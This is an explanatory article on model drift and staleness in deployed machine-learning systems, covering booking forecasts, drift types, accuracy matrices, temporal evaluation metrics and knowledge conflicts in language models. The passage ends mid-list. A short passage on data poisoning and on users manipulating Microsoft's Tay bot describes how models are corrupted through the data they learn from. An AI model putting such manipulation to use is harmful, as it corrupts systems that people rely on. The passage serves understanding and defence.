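# Model rigidity and overstay: measuring how deployed machine-learning systems resist new data

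## What does it mean for a deployed model to resist new data?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from patterns in past data, not from rules written by a programmer. Banks use these models to flag fraud, travel companies use them to forecast bookings, and people ask language models questions. A model is deployed once people act on its outputs. The patterns it learned can then stop holding. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud detector that learned shopping habits from before the pandemic and was then used on quite different ones. Deployed models differ a good deal in how far they respond to such a change and how long they take. Several research fields measure this difference, mostly under separate names.

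### A booking forecast that has gone out of date

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the ideas. A travel company wants to predict 30 days ahead how many bookings it will end up with for a given date. When the company last trained its model, 60% of final bookings were in by that point. Since then travellers have started to book later, and the true share is now 40%.

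A forecast can be made with a single division. *Lead Times in Flux* (Katz, Savage and Coles, 2025) describes the pickup method, which divides the bookings so far by the share that had usually arrived by this stage. Suppose 400 bookings are in, the usual share was 60%, and the final total will be 1,000. The model forecasts 400/0.6 = 667, which is a third too low. The percentage error would be the same for a company of any size, because the forecast always equals the true total times 0.4/0.6. In the paper's simulated example, a town has 723 bookings in hand and an old share of 69%, so the method forecasts about 1,050 against an actual 1,200.

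The error is hard to spot from inside the company. A year earlier, a date on track for 1,000 bookings would have had 600 at this stage, and now it has 400. Either demand has fallen by a third or the same number of people are booking later. The company can't tell which from the count alone, and the old model calculates a fall in demand in both cases.

The model's 60% came from training. A training algorithm compares the model's predictions with what happened, scores the mismatch as a number called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines parameters as the weights and biases that a model learns during training. The booking model has one parameter, the share. A large language model is trained in broadly the same way but has billions of parameters. Most are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes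 as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes.

Now suppose the company retrains on equal amounts of data from before and after the change. If the loss is the squared gap between the model's share *s* and the observed share, training minimises (0.6 − *s*)² + (0.4 − *s*)², which is smallest at *s* = 0.5. The new forecast is 400/0.5 = 800, which is better but still 20% short, and the model now has the wrong share for both the old data and the new. A model trained only on current data learns *s* = 0.4 and forecasts 1,000.

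The model that still forecasts 667 is a frozen model, meaning a deployed model whose parameters have not changed since its last training. The one that forecasts 1,000 is a reference model, a comparison model trained on current data. Katz's version is a "shadow", usually a lightweight model that the company retrains often and runs beside the deployed one. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use an "oracle", which they retrain on each period after the fact. They compare against it because accuracy may also fall when later data is harder for any model to predict. Staleness is the part of the present error that a reference model would avoid. In the booking case, it accounts for the whole shortfall of 333. If travellers had also become more erratic and the reference model had forecast only 900, staleness would account for 233 of the 333.

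### Three kinds of resistance

**No update.** The 667 is an example of this case. The learning algorithm is not at fault, because it has not run since the change. According to Katz, continuous updating is expensive and organisations have to get through validation steps, deployment pipelines and governance rules, so they save up data and retrain in batches, leaving the model unchanged in between.

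The 800 came from a **held-back update**. The company did retrain, but old data pulled the answer back towards the old share. An old model structure can also hold back an update, even when all the data is new. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) distinguishes refreshing the parameters of the existing model form from choosing a new form, two jobs that the word "retraining" tends to blur. Suppose that only 20% of domestic guests now book by 30 days before arrival, while 60% of foreign guests still do, and that the two groups are equal in size. A model that allows only one share for all guests, refitted on nothing but current data, settles on 40%. It does well on an average date. Then a trade fair draws 1,000 foreign bookings, 600 of them are in at 30 days, and the model forecasts 600/0.4 = 1,500. More fresh data will not help, because the model cannot represent the difference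 between the groups. Such a split is plausible, since Katz and colleagues found that in 2020 the median lead time of Airbnb bookings to San Francisco rose 42% for international trips and fell 11% for domestic ones.

In cases of **overridden evidence**, the new facts reach the model as part of its input, but its output does not reflect them. This can happen in a language model, which can take a fact from either its training or its input, but not in the one-parameter booking model, whose only input is a count.

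New data can enter a deployed model through its weights or its prompt. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights. The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model with the question. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares the two routes for some data *D*. When *D* is in the prompt, the model computes a temporary memory from it and predicts with its original weights. Fine-tuning writes *D* into the weights, and the model then predicts without *D* in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and appends them to the user's question, uses the prompt route at scale. Data in a prompt affects the answers given with that prompt but doesn't change the weights for other users.

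*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave pretrained models the same information in the prompt and through finetuning, and tested what they could infer from it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. This is evidence against assuming that the prompt is generally the weaker route.

Suppose a language model has the forecaster's job. Its training text is full of the 60% figure, and the prompt contains a memo with the new 40%. If it still answers 667, it has used what researchers call parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights, instead of the memo. A prompt that contradicts parametric knowledge creates a knowledge conflict. How often models keep the stored answer depends heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts an experiment in which models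 kept it 47% of the time with another in which they followed the prompt 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence in the prompt.

The output alone does not show which kind of resistance a model has. The frozen booking model and the language model that did not use the memo both produce 667. The booking model needs a training run to correct its output, whereas the language model already had the right number in its input.

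### What can change in the data

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets. Where the difference arises over time, the usual term is concept drift. In the definition that Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) give in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, drift has occurred between times *t*₀ and *t*₁ if, for some input *X*,

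*p*ₜ₀(*X*, *y*) ≠ *p*ₜ₁(*X*, *y*),

where *y* is the outcome and *p* is their joint distribution. That distribution splits into *p*(*X*), how often each input turns up, and *p*(*y*|*X*), which outcomes go with it.

Real drift changes *p*(*y*|*X*). In the booking case, *X* is the count at 30 days and *y* is the final total. A count of 400 used to go with a total of 667 and now goes with 1,000. Virtual drift changes *p*(*X*) and leaves *p*(*y*|*X*) alone. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that learned from autumn data and starts to receive winter data, although a given set of readings still implies the same weather as before. Such a model may do badly because it has seen few cases like these, but the relation it learned has not become false.

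Usage of "real" and "virtual" drift varies. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) calls drift real if it damages the model's performance and virtual if it has not yet done so. By that definition, the winter case changes from virtual to real drift as soon as accuracy drops. The definition by distributions is safer for measuring resistance because it leaves the effect on performance to be measured separately.

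Drift also has a pace. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start, an end and a width, the distance between them. Sudden drift has zero width: a chemical plant replaces a sensor, and the new one has a different calibration. In gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist for a while, as when a news reader moves from articles about houses to articles about holiday homes but keeps going back to the houses. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, like a sensor that slowly wears out. (The sensors and the news reader are from Gama and colleagues.)

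Gradual and incremental drift can be impossible to tell apart in an average. The share at 30 days can follow the same slide from 60% to 40% whether travellers switch one by one from early to late booking or every traveller's booking window shrinks by a day or two each month. Real booking data seem to require a model that allows a slower change than a step. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, models Airbnb's pandemic-era lead times with a transition whose speed is a parameter, so the fitted change can be anything from a slow slide to a near-instant jump.

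### Rigidity and overstay

Rigidity concerns the rate of response: how little, or how slowly, a model's outputs move when new data justify a move. A simple way to put a number on the response is to divide the distance the output moved by the distance it should have moved:

response = (updated − frozen) / (reference − frozen).

For the model retrained on half old and half new data, this ratio is (800 − 667)/(1,000 − 667) = 0.4. The parameter moved halfway, from 60% to 50%, but the forecast moved only 40% of the way because dividing by a share is not linear. It is therefore better to measure rigidity from a model's outputs than from its parameters.

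For a model that updates continually, the rate is its gain, the fraction of each new prediction error by which it adjusts its estimate. Suppose the booking model starts with a share of 50% and updates it monthly with a gain of 0.5, while every month's data show exactly 40%. Over three updates, the share falls from 50% to 45%, 42.5% and then 41.25%, and the forecast rises from 800 to 889, 941 and then 970, which is within 5% of the true value of 1,000. With a gain of 0.1, the forecast takes 15 updates to get that close.

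Overstay is how long a model, or an assumption inside it, stays in use after the conditions that justified it have ended. If the company can tolerate an error of 5%, the two models above overstay by four months and 22 months. In practice they would overstay a little longer, since nobody knows the true share for a date until that date arrives. A more rigid model can have a shorter overstay. A frozen model that someone replaces after three weeks has an overstay of three weeks, although its response is zero. The model with a gain of 0.1 overstays by nearly two years, even though it responds to every batch of data it gets.

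*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) reports a measured case from Airbnb, where a change in payment policy on 26 January 2024 shifted the timing of bookings. Under a twice-yearly retraining calendar, the model would have stayed stale until 28 June, 22 weeks later. An alternative rule, which triggers retraining when evidence of a shift has built up, fired on 8 March, after six weeks. This is one event in company data that outsiders cannot inspect, and Katz offers it only as an illustration.

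Neither rigidity nor overstay is a standard metric. The established terms closest to rigidity are gain and learning rate; the balance between stability and plasticity in continual learning research; and, for language models, the rate at which answers follow the prompt in a knowledge conflict. Overstay corresponds to adaptation lag (the time from a change in the data to the model's recovery), detection delay, and the period after the "stability horizon". Iovine and colleagues use that term for the span over which an old model keeps an acceptable fraction of the reference model's accuracy. Staleness and Katz's "learning debt" (the divergence between what continuous updating would have produced and what the frozen model contains) are measures of a gap at one moment, not rates or durations.

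### When resistance is right

The first date on which the company sees 40% of its bookings in could be a fluke. If the model jumps straight to 0.4 and then meets an ordinary date, with 600 bookings in hand, it forecasts 1,500. That is 50% too high, a bigger miss than the 33% from failing to notice a real change. Gama and colleagues therefore ask for models that are "adaptive to changes, but robust to noise", and they do not count a one-off outlier as drift. For Khan and Sadaoui, a new pattern has to stay stable for some time before it can be told from noise. A model that avoids reacting to flukes will thus overstay to some extent, and how much overstay to accept depends on how noisy the data are and how fast the world really changes.

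New data can also be wrong. If a partner website starts delivering its bookings a week late, the share at 30 days will drop even though travellers' behaviour has not changed. Attackers sometimes plant examples for a model to learn from, and *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) collects cases of this data poisoning. In one medical study, malicious samples making up 8% of the training set led to wrong doses for half of the patients. Microsoft designed its Twitter bot Tay to improve its language by learning from users' messages. Tay had very low rigidity, so when users sent it abuse, much of it coordinated, it produced so many offensive messages that Microsoft took it down within 16 hours.

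Whether a model should resist evidence in a prompt also depends on whether the evidence is true. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes a typical test of knowledge conflict, which puts the sentence "The capital of France is London" before a question about France. A model that answers "Paris" is right to keep its parametric knowledge despite the evidence in its input. If the prompt instead contained a true report of something that happened after the model's training, the same behaviour would be a fault.

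## How long does a model stay accurate if nobody updates it?

A frozen model does not respond to new data at all, so the thing to measure is how long it remains usable. Researchers train a model on data from one period, leave it alone, and test it on data from later periods. Iovine and colleagues write *A*(*t*, *τ*) for the accuracy of a model trained on data from time *t* and tested on data from time *τ*. Several training dates and several test dates give a table of such values, the accuracy matrix. Here is an invented one:

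| Trained on | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | – | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 2025 | – | – | 0.75 |

Each row shows how one frozen model performs as it ages, and each column compares models of different ages on the same test. The diagonal shows the reference models, each tested on fresh examples from its own training year. The 2023 model loses 18 points in two years, but a model trained on 2025 data scores only 3 points higher on the 2025 test. Most of the drop therefore happened because 2025 was a harder year for any model.

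### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual way of testing a model doesn't fit in this matrix, because it shuffles all the examples regardless of date, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) points out that this gives an unbiased estimate of future error only if future examples come from the same distribution as past ones.

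Testing on a random split can greatly overstate how well a malware detector will work on later apps. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested a detector called Drebin on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of malware caught. When they split the apps at random into training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of the next four years, it averaged 0.50. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.49.

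Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split will usually put a few members of each family into the training set, but a detector in real use has to classify families that did not exist when it was trained. Part of the gap may also be due to the amount of training data, since the detectors in the random-split tests were trained on nine-tenths of the apps from five years and the one in the time-ordered test on apps from a single year.

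A realistic test requires more than sorting apps by date. Kan and colleagues also require the harmless and malicious apps in each test period to come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android functions they call. The share of malware in the test must also match real life. One version of Drebin scored 0.39 on a time-ordered test with 10% malware and 0.80 on a test with 90%. It was no better at catching malware in the second test, but there were fewer harmless apps for it to flag by mistake.

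To compare detectors over a whole test period, Kan and colleagues use the Area Under Time. For *N* test periods with scores *P*₁ to *P*_N,

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ (*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

Area Under Time is the average height of the curve of score against time. For the top row of the matrix above, it is (0.87 + 0.78)/2 = 0.825. Drebin's Area Under Time over 48 months is 0.50.

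Because the measure is an average, it hides how performance changes within the period. Drebin's values for the four separate years were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. In three-month windows, its value fell to 0.31 early in the third year, rose to 0.55 late in the fourth, and then dropped to 0.14 in the final quarter. The choice of period can also change which detector looks better. Over 24 months the neural network led Drebin by 0.64 to 0.61, but over 48 months Drebin led by 0.50 to 0.49. The measure also doesn't include a reference model, so a month of apps that are unusually hard to classify lowers it just as an ageing detector does.

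### Dividing by what a fresh model could do

Iovine and colleagues designed their measures to remove the effect of harder data. The basic one is the Temporal Transfer Ratio:

*g*(*t*, *τ*) = *A*(*t*, *τ*) / *A*(*τ*, *τ*).

The 2023 model's ratio in 2025 is 0.72/0.75 = 0.96, meaning it has kept 96% of the accuracy that was available. If the reference model had reached 0.90 in 2025, the same fall from 0.90 to 0.72 would give a ratio of 0.80, and retraining would add 18 percentage points of accuracy instead of 3. Iovine and colleagues set the ratio to 1 if the old model beats the reference model.

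In a real example, the Yearbook dataset, the task is to classify the gender of American high-school students from portraits taken between 1930 and 2013. One model frozen around 1970 fell from about 99% accuracy in its own period to 77% on later photographs, which was still about 90% of the reference accuracy. This implies a reference accuracy of roughly 86%, so about 13 of the 22 points lost would have been lost anyway and about 9 were due to staleness.

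Two further measures build on the ratio. The **Temporal Adaptation Score** is the model's average accuracy over the next *n* periods divided by the average accuracy of the reference models for those periods. For the 2023 model it is (0.84 + 0.72)/(0.88 + 0.75) = 0.96. The **Stability Horizon** is the time for which the ratio stays at or above a chosen threshold *δ*:

SH(*t*) = max{*h* ≥ 0 : *g*(*t*, *t* + *h*) ≥ *δ*}.

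With *δ* = 0.9, the 2023 model passes in both 2024 and 2025, and the table ends before it fails, so its Stability Horizon is at least two years. The formula uses the last period in which the model passes, even if it failed in earlier ones. For example, if the threshold were 0.6 and the ratios over four years were 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the horizon would be four years, although the model was below the threshold for two of those years.

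The **Drift Horizon** is meant to give the time at which a change in performance becomes evident. It adds up the differences between the model's later accuracy and its starting accuracy, subtracting a small tolerance *ε* each time, until the total passes a limit *λ*:

*S*ₕ = max(0, *S*ₕ₋₁ + |*A*(*t*, *t* + *h*) − *A*(*t*, *t*)| − *ε*), starting from *S*₀ = 0.

The Drift Horizon is the first *h* at which *S*ₕ > *λ*. In this example, *ε* = 0.02 and *λ* = 0.15. The 2023 model has dropped 6 points after one year, so *S*₁ = 0.04. After two years it has dropped 18 points, which gives *S*₂ = 0.20 and a Drift Horizon of two years.

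This same model still has 96% of the reference accuracy. The Drift Horizon contains no reference model, so it is affected by the difficulty of the later data, which the ratio was supposed to remove. It also counts improvements as drift because it ignores the sign of each difference. It may still be useful for detecting that something has changed, but it isn't a good measure of staleness.

### The satellite-image results

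Iovine and colleagues applied these measures to satellite images from 2002 to 2017, in which a model has to recognise how people are using the land. The images belong to a benchmark that Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled for testing models on data later than their training data. The results for four of the six training methods were:

| Method | Accuracy in training year | Accuracy in later years | Temporal Adaptation Score | Mean Stability Horizon | Mean Drift Horizon |
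|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |

Fine-tuning here means continuing to train one model on each new year's images and saving a version each year to test on later years' images. MoCo had the highest accuracy in its training year but lost about a third of it afterwards. Anyone choosing a model by its accuracy on current data would therefore have picked one of those that lost accuracy fastest.

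The 5.1-year figure for fine-tuning depends on a lenient threshold, *δ* = 0.6. At the average accuracy of 32.5%, a model could fall to just under 20% and still meet it. The figure is also a minimum, because the test covered only six years after each training date and four of the ten models in the average were still above the threshold at the end.

The mean Drift Horizon of 6.4 years is much weaker evidence. The ten values behind it are 2, 6 and eight 7s, where 7 is a placeholder for "did not cross the limit within six years". The 7s are censored values, meaning that those models crossed the limit at some unknown time after the observations stopped, if they crossed it at all. If all eight had crossed after 12 years, the mean would be 10.4. The data do show that two of the ten models drifted past the limit within six years. An average made up mostly of 7s will be close to 7 for any method.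 This can explain why the mean is around six years for most methods, which Iovine and colleagues suggest is a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working. A-GEM kept less than half of the reference accuracy and still got a Drift Horizon of 6.3 years.

The ratio can be misleadingly high when random guessing is fairly accurate. The Yearbook task has two possible answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.53 against a reference accuracy of 95%. A-GEM's worst accuracy on later photographs was 56.5%, only slightly better than chance, yet its worst Temporal Adaptation Score was 61.0%, enough to pass the threshold used for the satellite images. Those images have 62 land-use categories, so guessing would give a ratio of only about 0.05. A ratio of 0.6 is therefore close to chance in Yearbook but far above it for the satellite images. Subtracting the chance level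 from both accuracies would help. With a reference accuracy of 93%, an accuracy of 56.5% would then give a ratio of (0.565 − 0.5)/(0.93 − 0.5) = 0.15.

### How common is decay?

Yao and colleagues found that performance on their benchmark was on average 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. This isn't a reliable estimate for models in general, because they only accepted datasets on which performance fell substantially.

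A better-known figure, that 91% of models degrade, comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They simulated deployments rather than surveying deployed models. They applied four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) to each of 32 datasets, for 128 combinations. For each combination they ran 20,000 simulations, each with one year of training data, a random training date and a random model age. They then divided the squared error at that age by the squared error at the time of training. They saw degradation in 91% of the combinations, or about 116 of the 128.

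The paper gives no numerical cut-off for degradation, so it is hard to tell how serious the 116 cases were. The datasets are also less varied than "32 datasets from four industries" suggests. Fifteen are flight delays at American airports and eleven are share prices, and delays at different airports tend to rise and fall together, as do the prices of different shares. The paper also doesn't compare the ageing models with a reference model. If a share price doubles and a model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples, even if a newly trained model would do no better.

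The study does show convincingly that decay depends on the combination of model and data. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues also found models whose typical error barely changed while the spread between good and bad cases grew, which a single average would miss. For this reason, some studies report the variation between periods as well as the mean. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained models on radiology reports from 2017 and scored them in 90-day windows from 2018 to 2022. A one-billion-parameter model had a mean F1 of 0.615 with a standard deviation of 0.100, and a four-billion-parameter model in the same family had a mean of 0.871 with a standard deviation of 0.062.

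An older study gives a good idea of how much the task matters. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, worked down the columns of the matrix instead of along the rows. They fixed a test period and varied the training period, so that every model faced the same questions and differences in difficulty dropped out. If *S*(*t*′→*t*) is the score of a model trained at *t*′ and tested at *t*, they calculate

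*D*(*t*′→*t*) = −(*S*(*t*′→*t*) − *S*(*t*→*t*)) × sign(*t*′ − *t*)

and fit a straight line to *D* against the training date. The sign term makes models trained before and after the test date fall along one rising line. The slope, averaged over test dates, is the temporal degradation score. In the 2025 column above, the values of *D* for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are −3, −1 and 0 points, and the slope is 1.5 points per year.

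Luu and colleagues measured how quickly the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, declined on eight tasks. It lost 7.72 F1 points per year when predicting a politician's party from a tweet, but only 0.26 when predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. Twitter alone doesn't explain the difference, since the loss was just 0.96 points per year for recognising whether a name in a tweet is a person, an organisation or a place. In the party task, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model trained on the 2015 tweets scored 48.4 on those from 2020, while one trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0. A yearly rate is a convenient summary, but it treats the decline as steady and so obscures any sudden drop.

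### Decay in language models

Thomas and colleagues built a matrix of this kind for language models. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of web text in three large collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and tested each one on every year. In place of accuracy they used the loss *L*(*s*, *t*), which measures how badly a model trained on year *s* predicts the text of year *t*. They subtracted the reference value where Iovine and colleagues divide by it:

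Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

This excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text. Deployment is always this harder case, because a model is trained on text older than the text it is used on. This is another reason to distrust random splits, which let a model train on text from after the test examples as well as before.

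Outsiders can't train a reference model for the largest commercial models, and raw scores by date are difficult to interpret. Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 two sets of dated questions. As the questions became more recent, its scores fell on a test of predicting citations in scientific papers but rose on questions about news articles. The model was the same in both cases, so the questions must account for at least some of the difference.

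In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem. They measured how many bits per character a model needs to encode new text (fewer means better prediction) and tracked the trend over time. It was flat for Wikipedia and upward for BBC news. But when GPT-4o classified about 500 samples from the two sources, it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 92% of the BBC texts as recent. New text about historical subjects, such as an article on the history of India, hardly tests whether a model is out of date. On scientific preprints, the bits per character dropped sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that researchers had begun to write more like chatbots, which would make models seem to improve even though they had not been updated.

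A natural place to look for a fall in factual accuracy is the knowledge cutoff, after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on financial facts that became public in that month. Models answer without searching. If accuracy declines significantly, *FinCutBench* fits a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and takes the first month of the low plateau as the boundary of the model's knowledge. The low plateau can be well above zero, since guessing among four options gets 25% right.

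They compare different models' answers to the same questions, instead of using a reference model, to check whether some months are simply harder. The boundary dates vary from model to model, and the questions can be used to locate some of them more precisely than others. The booking model gets worse as customers change, whereas a fact that never reached a language model's training data is missing from the day the model is released.

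However, a model can also be out of date about things that happened well before its cutoff, if people had not yet written much about them when it was trained. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for successive versions of software libraries. Where the way of calling a library had changed between versions, scores fell by 4.8 points towards the newest versions released before the cutoff, and by another 8.3 points for versions released after it. Scores stayed flat where nothing had changed. Even GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is later than every version in the test, did worse on the changed parts, and the gap widened for newer versions. *LibEvoBench* attributes this to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training.

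Measurements of accuracy go out of date as well. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets and compared ways of predicting the next year's score. Using only the latest year's score gave an average error about a third lower than averaging the scores from all past years. On a coding benchmark, predictions of the next month's score had more than twice as much error when they were based on a 12-month-old evaluation as when they were based on a one-month-old evaluation.

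### Models that barely decay

A model may lose little accuracy over time on some tasks. *Test of Time* (2025) tested language models on newly synthesised mathematics and physics questions for each month from May 2023 to June 2025. Accuracy did not drop consistently after the models' cutoffs, and some models did slightly better. These problems mainly require methods that don't change from month to month, so the result is not evidence that the same models would stay accurate on financial news.

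A more surprising case comes from Google, because the data do change. Google uses a model to predict how long each virtual machine in its data centres will run, which helps it decide which machines to put on the same physical computer. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy remained stable for several months after deployment.

The design also limits the damage from a wrong prediction. Google's scheduler reruns the model while a machine is running, with the time it has run so far as an input, so the predictions respond to new evidence about each machine even though the parameters stay frozen. For one group of machines, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days, but once a machine has run for a day, the expected remaining time is four days. The F1 score for predicting whether a machine will last more than a week rises from about 0.8 at the start to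 over 0.9 once the machine has run for 40% of its life.

That does not protect the model from changes in what customers run. Ling and colleagues found that new workloads arrived and old ones changed their behaviour, and they recommend retraining about once a month to keep accuracy high. This is consistent with "stable for several months" only if the two statements allow for different amounts of lost accuracy. Any Stability Horizon also depends on the threshold chosen. A model that can look good for years at a threshold of 0.6 might need replacing within weeks at 0.99.

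## How can a stale model be told from a robust one?

The basic test for staleness is to run the frozen model and a reference model on the same current examples, which neither was trained on, and compare both scores with a minimum the user sets in advance.

| | Reference model does well | Reference model does poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen model does well** | The frozen model has been robust to this shift | The reference model had too little data or has fitted noise |
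| **Frozen model does poorly** | The frozen model is stale | The task has become harder, both models lack an input they need, the recorded outcomes are wrong, or the data pipeline has a fault |

The frozen booking model is stale, since its reference model forecasts correctly. If a fault in the data feed instead dropped a random share of each day's bookings, both models would do badly, and retraining wouldn't help much until someone repaired the feed.

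The problem can also lie in the reference model. If travellers have not changed but the company trains its reference model on just three unusual dates, that model learns patterns peculiar to those dates, and the frozen model forecasts better. A reference model may also do worse because it is simpler, as Katz's lightweight shadows are. One check is to train a model of the same form on an equally small sample of old data and test it on other old data. If it does badly there too, the shift probably didn't cause the reference model's poor score.

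Without a minimum score, a Temporal Transfer Ratio close to 1 can be misleading, because both models may be bad. Accuracies of 0.72 and 0.75 give a ratio of 0.96, but both are too low if the user needs an accuracy of 0.85. Small gaps in accuracy may also be due to chance. With 400 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

Two models that both perform well can still give different outputs. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) describes two hypothetical thermometers with learned calibrations that both pass the usual accuracy checks but disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. If a weather station replaced one with the other, its records could show a change in the climate that never happened.

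### What steady accuracy can hide

A frozen model that passes the test has been robust only to whatever changed during the test period, which may be very little. For example, if a model forecast well for three years while travellers booked at the usual time, those forecasts don't show how well it would do if travellers began booking late.

A model's accuracy can also stay high while its probabilities become wrong. A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives half of the patients a 10% risk of death and the other half a 20% risk, and then a better treatment halves both risks. Every predicted risk is now twice the true risk. But if the hospital counts any risk below 50% as a prediction of survival, the model predicts survival for everyone, and its accuracy rises from 85% to 92.5% because more patients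 survive. The model still ranks the two groups in the right order, so a measure of ranking would barely change either.

Average accuracy can hide a group for which the model fails. Suppose nine-tenths of patients belong to one group and the rest to another. A frozen model is right for 92% of the first group and 50% of the second, while a reference model is right for 90% and 80%. Their overall accuracies are similar, at 87.8% and 89%, but the frozen model is 30 percentage points less accurate for the smaller group.

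A study from MIT found large groups of this kind. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and tested them on data like their training data and on data from a new setting. Models that did better in the old setting usually did better in the new one. The researchers then searched the new data for subsets where this correlation was −0.3 or below, meaning that models that did better in the old setting tended to do worse. The largest such subset was 6% of the data for a task of recognising objects in sketches, and 75% for chest X-rays. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new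 data". The paper supports a slightly weaker claim, because a negative correlation doesn't require the best model to come last.

The X-ray task used 1,800 models trained on images from four collections and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the old and new images was 0.86 across all of the new images, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

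Salaudeen and colleagues took good precautions against finding a negative correlation by luck, which is a risk when a search is designed to produce one. They selected the images using some models and measured the correlation on others, and the result held when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not just the hard ones. The 6–75% range shouldn't be used as an estimate for ageing models, because the shifts were mostly between things such as hospitals or image styles, not dates.

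Few organisations can train a thousand models to look for a failing group, so it is more practical to apply the four-case test separately to each group that might matter. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for searching for subgroups with unusually large losses, either over time or after a move to a new site. Users have to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding, preferably with help from experts in the field.

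### Splitting a fall in performance into its causes

Virtual drift (a change in the inputs) and real drift (a change in the relation between inputs and outputs) can both lower a frozen model's performance, often at the same time. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much of the drop comes from each.

Suppose that the travel company has a second model, which predicts whether a guest will cancel:

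| Guests | Share of old data | Share of new data | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 75% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Foreign | 25% | 75% | 30% | 30% |

The overall error has risen by 12.5 points, from 15% to 27.5%. The company now has more foreign guests, who were always harder to predict, and the model has also become worse at predicting domestic guests because the relation it learned for them has changed. The size of each effect depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the mix of guests first, at the old error rates, attributes 10 points to the mix and 2.5 to the changed relation. Changing the error rates first, with the old mix, attributes 5 points to the mix and 7.5 to the changed relation.

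Cai and colleagues avoid having to choose an order by comparing the old and new error rates on a third mix of inputs, *S*, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the old and new frequencies of input *x*, its weight in *S* is proportional to

*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

Here both kinds of guest get the same weight, so *S* is half domestic and half foreign. Let *P* and *Q* be the old and new data, and *R*_P(*x*) and *R*_Q(*x*) the model's average loss on input *x* under the old and new relations. The rise in loss is then the sum of three terms:

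- E_S[*R*_P] − E_P[*R*_P], the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones;
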